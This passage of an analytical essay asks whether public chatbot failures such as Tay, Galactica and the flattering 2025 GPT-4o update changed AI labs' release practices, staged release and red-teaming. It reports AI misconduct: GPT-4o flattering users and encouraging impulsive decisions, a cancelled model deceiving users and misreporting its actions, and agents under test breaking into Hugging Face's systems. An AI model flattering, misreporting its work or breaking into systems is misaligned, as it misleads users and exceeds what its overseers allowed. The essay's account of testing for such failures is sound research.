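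Misinformation was the most common fault, accounting for more than a third of cases, and a filter that only checks for offensive language can't detect it. This helps explain why a company could adopt a standard filter after one scandal and soon have another.

The language models did much better, but the comparison favoured them. Le Jeune and colleagues had given them the study's own categories of harm, and GPT-4o had also drafted the corrected replies that it later judged. The scoring also favoured some of the moderation tools. If a tool couldn't follow a whole conversation, the researchers counted a harmful conversation as caught even when the tool had flagged only the user's message. They warn against treating such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark. Still, the results suggest that by 2025 it was possible to catch many of these failures, though not with the most basic filters.

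### What OpenAI said it had missed

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT too flattering. The chatbot endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers at Facebook had already described a similar fault in 2021, which they called the "Yea-sayer" effect.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Willison (2025), a software developer, called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the longer one published on 2 May to a good report on a service outage.

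In the longer account, OpenAI said that its automated tests of behaviour had looked good, but that none of the tests required for a launch measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it because of the favourable user data, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI also suspected that the problem came from its new practice of training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people tend to reward agreement. The trial had the same weakness, because a flattering chatbot will do well in a test of whether users like it. Microsoft had made a related mistake in 2016, when it tested whether Tay was pleasant to talk to. Most of the OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch covered misuse by malicious users. Those tests would not have revealed a chatbot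 that harmed ordinary users by agreeing with them.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its launch process and to let faults such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and would announce even small updates and their known limitations.

Both companies published something outsiders can check. xAI's published prompt lets anyone read the instructions Grok is meant to follow, which is more direct evidence than a promise. But it doesn't show how xAI tests its changes, and it might not include old instructions that came in through other code. OpenAI's account is better evidence of learning because it identifies the checks that failed and what should replace them. Users can see whether OpenAI announces updates and lists their limitations, but they can't see whether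 a tester's doubts would now stop a launch unless OpenAI stops one and the public finds out.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

The public did find out about one such case in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do more complex tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what it was authorised to do and for how it reported its work to users. The Wall Street Journal found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose its actions accurately, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

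In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used its deception tests more to track progress than to block a launch. Sixteen months later, it stopped a launch partly over deception, which fits well with the promise it made that May.

A more recent incident is probably a stronger influence, though. During testing in summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company then paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds". According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also said it had built lessons from the incident into the safety measures for GPT-6 Astra, the version before the cancelled one. But the incident involved agents under test, so it was not a public chatbot failure.

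OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In August, by contrast, OpenAI itself had told a reporter that it was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). A company has some reason, as critics said of GPT-2, to announce that its model is too powerful to release, but less reason to announce that the model misleads users.

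The public therefore seldom learns of cancelled releases, which makes labs seem to learn from failures less often than they do. If a lab caught nine out of ten faulty models before launch, outsiders would see only the tenth and might conclude that its tests did not work. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for scrapping the model but objects that a private company should not be the one to make that decision. A company that makes it alone can usually also choose whether to disclose it.

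## Would release practices have changed anyway?

To judge how much public chatbot failures changed release practices, we have to estimate what labs would have done without them. Most would probably have restricted their largest models anyway, because those models were becoming more capable and more valuable. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, ten years after Tay, labs had many reasons besides past failures to hold back a model. The failures probably had more effect on which faults labs tested for than on whether they restricted models.

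### When labs began to restrict access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), from Hugging Face, is the best overview of these years. It covers publicised systems from 2018 to 2022 that generate text, images or other media, and sorts them into six levels of access based on how their developers first released them.

| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most a description | Gopher (DeepMind), Imagen (Google) |
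| Staged | The system in steps over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A page or chat app to type into | ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney |
| Developer interface | A connection for their own software | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything behind them | OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | BLOOM, GPT-J |

The scale mixes the timing of a release with the degree of access. Anyone could download the small version of GPT-2 on its first day, yet the scale ranks GPT-2 as more closed than GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI never published.

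Solaiman found that developers were mostly open until OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and that restrictions on language models then became more common. Models with fewer than six billion parameters generally remained more open, while large companies tended to close their more powerful ones. The numbers of new systems and closed systems both rose sharply after 2021. Google and DeepMind were the most common owners of closed systems, while OpenAI usually restricted access without closing it completely.

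This timing fits GPT-2 much better than Tay, since labs were still fairly open in 2018, two years after Tay's failure. But Solaiman's data start in 2018, so they can't show whether labs were even more open before Tay. The trends also leave out models that developers trained further on human feedback, such as ChatGPT. A company willing to publish a raw language model for researchers might still refuse to put a chatbot on Twitter.

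Labs also published small models and withheld large ones, as with GPT-2. The large models' greater capability, commercial value and running costs could each explain this pattern, but fear of another Tay doesn't.

BLOOM, which is about as large as GPT-3, helps separate these explanations. More than 1,000 researchers built it in a project called BigScience and published it under a licence that prohibits certain uses. They evidently worried about misuse, but they had no product to protect. So neither a model's size nor the fear of misuse forces a developer to keep it closed. But a purely commercial explanation doesn't fit Google, which kept its systems closed even though it wasn't selling access to them. Google was more likely protecting its search business and its reputation.

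Since 2022, labs have moved toward both closed and open releases. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models from 2025 through an interface, and that such releases have risen steadily since 2020. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the number of open-weight models, and of developers making them, has grown faster than the number of closed ones since 2023. Chatbots kept failing in public during those years, so the growth of open models would be surprising if such failures had been the main reason for closing models.

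### The trace each explanation would leave

The table sets public failures beside seven rival explanations. Several can be true at once.

| Explanation | Trace we would expect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public failures | Changes soon after a failure that address the same fault | Good for Zo and the second Luda; poor for GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
| More capable models | Labs restrict large models and publish small ones | Good |
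| Fear of misuse | Labs name particular abuses, look for them and relax if they find none | Good for OpenAI |
| Revenue from paid access | Labs that sell access keep the weights; non-commercial projects publish them | Good for OpenAI |
| Cost of running large models | Labs offer interfaces to people who can't afford the computers | Good, but it doesn't explain withholding weights |
| Criticism from researchers and staff | Changes match what the critics asked for | Mixed |
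| Privacy and consumer law | Changes follow rulings or lawsuits | Good for Scatter Lab; poor for most labs before 2023 |
| Competition | Labs launch soon after a competitor, or publish weights to attract users | Good after ChatGPT |

OpenAI gave three of these explanations itself when it offered GPT-3 through an interface instead of publishing the models. OpenAI (2020) said that selling access would help pay for its research, that the models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could otherwise benefit from them, and that an interface made it easier to respond to misuse. It did not mention Tay or any other company's chatbot.

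OpenAI put money first on that list, which a company that only wanted to look responsible would not do. The second reason, high running costs, explains why OpenAI offered an interface but not why it withheld the weights, since it could have done both.

The evidence that fear of misuse affected a release is clearer for GPT-2. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI wrote that it became confident enough to publish the full model because it had seen no significant misuse of the smaller versions. A company afraid of embarrassment would have looked for offensive replies instead.

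Researchers criticized OpenAI for withholding GPT-2 and other companies for releasing models too freely, so labs faced pressure both to release more and to release less. Solaiman cites a survey in which about half of language processing researchers thought developers should be responsible for the misuse of systems they publish. Critics disagreed less about documentation, and nearly all wanted more of it. Companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI, and then fell to about 41 in 2025. Outside scrutiny may have produced the rise. The 2025 score comes from a redesigned index, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

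Law can explain only a little of how labs released models before 2023. *GPT-SW3* (2023), which describes a language model for the Nordic languages, lists the European Union's data protection law among developers' reasons for withholding weights, along with commercial advantage and misuse. Consumer lawsuits came later and could hardly have shaped releases between 2018 and 2022. In May 2025 a US judge allowed a mother to sue Google and Character.AI over her son's suicide, and Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025) called the case one of the first in the country to accuse an AI company of failing to protect children from psychological harm.

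### Galactica and ChatGPT

Meta opened Galactica's demo on 15 November 2022, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT 15 days later. Both models confidently made up facts. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, observed that ChatGPT made "all the same kinds of mistakes that its predecessors did". Meta withdrew its demo within three days, but OpenAI kept ChatGPT available, and it had a million users within five days. So making up facts was not enough by itself to make a company withdraw a model.

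Meta and OpenAI had promised different things. Meta had offered Galactica as a scientific tool, so when it invented a reference, it failed at its intended job. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and expected little of it. Willison (2023) quotes an account of the launch in which employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

Joelle Pineau of Meta later blamed the gap in expectations, telling VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica was "absolutely a research project" but people suddenly treated it as a product they could use to write papers. But Ross Taylor, who led the project, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that his team had an agreement with Overleaf, a website where scientists write papers, to build Galactica into it as a writing assistant. The public's expectations were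 therefore not far from the team's own plans.

Galactica and ChatGPT both had warning labels, so the labels don't explain the difference. Training might, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on people's ratings and Meta had not done this with Galactica. The ratings made ChatGPT better at conversation, and *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* remarked on its finesse and its apologies for misbehaving. They did not make ChatGPT reliable, and OpenAI admitted in its announcement that this stage of training had no source of truth to check answers against.

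Taylor doubted that such training would have saved Galactica. He thought people distrusted Meta, partly because they remembered Facebook's role in the 2016 US election, and that the breakthrough was always going to come from a company with less "reputational baggage". But Meta had kept BlenderBot 3 online through bad press, so its reputation can't have been enough on its own to force Galactica's withdrawal, though it may have made the criticism harsher.

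The audience probably mattered more. Galactica was meant for scientists, who could recognise false claims about their own field and had professional reasons to object. Many of ChatGPT's users wanted a poem, a joke or a piece of code, where an invented fact does less harm or is soon noticed. Galactica's team had also made its worst fault more visible. Taylor said they raised the demo's temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more varied, because it improved the prose. The change also made the citations less accurate.

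Some of the difference may have been luck. Taylor said the launch would sometimes have succeeded "if we ran the universe several times over". He also hinted that Meta had closed the demo for surprising reasons that he might not be free to discuss. Pineau said Meta closed it so that people would not be misled into using it. If Taylor is right that Meta had other reasons, public anger may not have been the main cause even of this withdrawal.

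The anger over Galactica affected Meta's next release, according to Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. When asked why researchers had to fill in a form to get LLaMA, he replied that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face". This is unusually direct evidence because a senior person named a failure as the reason for a particular access rule while the rule was new. Galactica is therefore more likely to have influenced who could use LLaMA than the order of Meta's releases alone suggests.

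But LeCun was arguing with critics and wanted to show that their attacks had made research less open. Meta had also required people to apply for access to OPT-175B six months before Galactica. Galactica most likely gave Meta a reason to keep a restriction it already had, and perhaps to extend it to LLaMA's smaller versions.

### Would Google have released a chatbot years earlier without Tay?

The claim that Tay held the chatbot back rests on the first product manager's recollection and on some employees' early worries. Without Tay, the people arguing for a release would still have faced other objections, but not the most memorable one.

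The word "years" makes the claim hard to defend. Google opened Bard in March 2023. Launching even two years earlier would have meant March 2021, about a year after Google described Meena and before it had shown LaMDA to the public. By Brin's account, Google had also underinvested in the technology for years.

Google had reasons besides Tay to refuse a launch. Suppose it had four in all: Tay, the racist label in Google Photos, the company's AI principles and the risk to its search business. Suppose also that each had an independent 50% chance of being enough to stop a launch. Google would then hold back in 15 of the 16 equally likely combinations. Tay would be the only sufficient reason in one of those 15, so removing it would change the outcome in about 7% of the cases where Google holds back.

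The even chances are a guess, and the real reasons were not independent. It may also have taken several reasons together to stop a launch, in which case removing Tay could have mattered more. But Tay would still have been the easiest of the four to replace, because anyone who tested Meena for an afternoon could have seen that chatbots say foolish things.

Gaurav Nemade, the witness who blames Tay, also supplies a good argument against that claim. According to Kantrowitz, he is convinced that Google would have kept holding back its chatbot if OpenAI had not forced it to act. If he is right, Google was waiting for a competitor, and one would not have appeared any sooner without Tay. Gizmodo mentioned Tay in its report on Google's December 2022 staff meeting about ChatGPT, but as the reporter's own example.

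Google therefore probably would not have released a chatbot years earlier. It might have allowed a small public demo in 2020 or 2021. The team was asking for one, and it was the kind of release that fear of a scandal would most easily have stopped.

### Would there have been staged release without Tay?

Tay showed a large audience that a company could lose control of a language system within hours. It also led Satya Nadella to wonder publicly about something close to staged release. OpenAI's staff must have known about Tay, and by 2019 the public was ready to believe that a text generator could cause trouble. Staged release might have seemed stranger to people who had never seen a language system fail.

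Little else supports the claim. OpenAI's stated reasons concerned deliberate misuse. Studying small models before publishing large ones makes sense if the danger grows with the model's ability, but it would not have helped against the "repeat after me" game, which worked on a fairly simple bot.

Software companies had also long tested products with a limited group before a general launch, so AI labs could have adopted the practice without a public failure to prompt them. OpenAI used the software industry's term, "private beta", when it opened GPT-3 to selected customers.

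Later adopters of staged release had their own reasons for it, and none had a public chatbot failure to recover from. The developers of GPT-SW3 first gave the weights only to Nordic organisations and researchers whose applications they had checked by hand. They used this period to collect reports of flaws, then published the weights for anyone, including businesses. Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a website before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the first release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, describes researchers in Seattle releasing Grover, their fake-news model, in increments.

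Labs would almost certainly still have released some models in stages if Tay had never launched. Even without GPT-2, which gave the practice its name and its best-known example, some lab would probably have tried it once models became good enough to worry people.

### Would red-teaming have come later or been narrower?

Before looking at any evidence, we should expect this claim to be the most likely of the three because it is the easiest to satisfy. It supposes that no public failures happened, while the other two suppose only that Tay didn't, and it is true if red-teaming would have come later or been narrower.

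There is little reason to think that red-teaming would have come much later without the public chatbot failures, since companies' AI red teams grew mainly out of computer security. Microsoft's team was still doing mostly security work in 2021, so Tay can't have done much to speed its move into testing what chatbots say.

That delay is also the best argument that red-teaming would have been narrower without the public failures. Security specialists look for ways to break into a system or steal from it, and a chatbot that insults people may still be secure in that sense. Someone had to persuade labs that it was worth attacking a model to find offensive text, and researchers at Facebook and DeepMind used Tay to help make that case. Later failures widened red-teaming again. For example, OpenAI promised launch tests for flattery after its 2025 update to ChatGPT went wrong.

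Labs could have discovered some of these faults without any scandal, as Facebook did by testing BlenderBot and OpenAI did by monitoring GPT-3. But staff who find many faults in testing have to choose which to fix first, and it is much harder for a manager to postpone fixing one that newspapers have reported.

Without public failures, red-teaming would probably have started at about the same time but covered less, at least for the first few years. The flattery case is better evidence for this than the Tay case, because OpenAI itself identified the missing test within days of the failure.

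### Records that could still decide the matter

Launch reviews would be the most useful documents. Someone at Google probably wrote down why executives refused to release its chatbot, Meena. If reviewers in 2020 considered whether strangers could make Meena repeat slurs, that would be strong evidence for Tay's influence, while a review limited to invented facts and advertising revenue would be strong evidence against it. The Microsoft equivalent would be the record of Zo's approval in late 2016, which could show whether the company required anyone to try the tricks that had worked on Tay before it approved the release.

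Lawsuits can force companies to hand over such records, but the cases often end before the records become public. In the cases over children's deaths and psychological harm, lawyers argued that Google shared responsibility because Character.AI's founders had developed the technology at Google and left after it refused to release their chatbot. Google's reasons for refusing could well have become an issue at trial. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Character.AI were settling, so the public may never learn what those records contain.

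Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reported that another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about this. If the directors did not know about the launch beforehand, we can't learn from the minutes of their meetings whether anyone considered Galactica's failure two weeks earlier when planning it. We would need messages between the people who prepared the launch.

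Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, also confirmed at the trial that Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India went ahead before the safety board had evaluated the model, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Testimony like this can add to press reports, but trials also produce many unproven claims. Musk's lawyer contended that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, but the expert he questioned about it was there only to say what it would mean if it were true, as Piedmont Exedra explained.

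Interviews would take less work, but the results would depend heavily on who was interviewed. Most of what we know about Google's refusals to launch comes from people who wanted to launch and lost the argument. The executives who said no have explained themselves mainly in public, after the fact. Some insiders may also have become harder to interview. Google rehired both of Character.AI's founders in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal, and one of them, Noam Shazeer, now helps lead its work on Gemini, so he has less freedom to criticise the company than he had in 2023.

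An interviewer should ask these people what they were afraid of before mentioning Tay, because almost anyone who worked on chatbots will agree that Tay mattered once someone brings it up. Interviewing them separately and requesting emails or notes from before ChatGPT's launch would also help. One manager's written warning about Tay from 2020 would be more convincing than the recollections of ten managers today.
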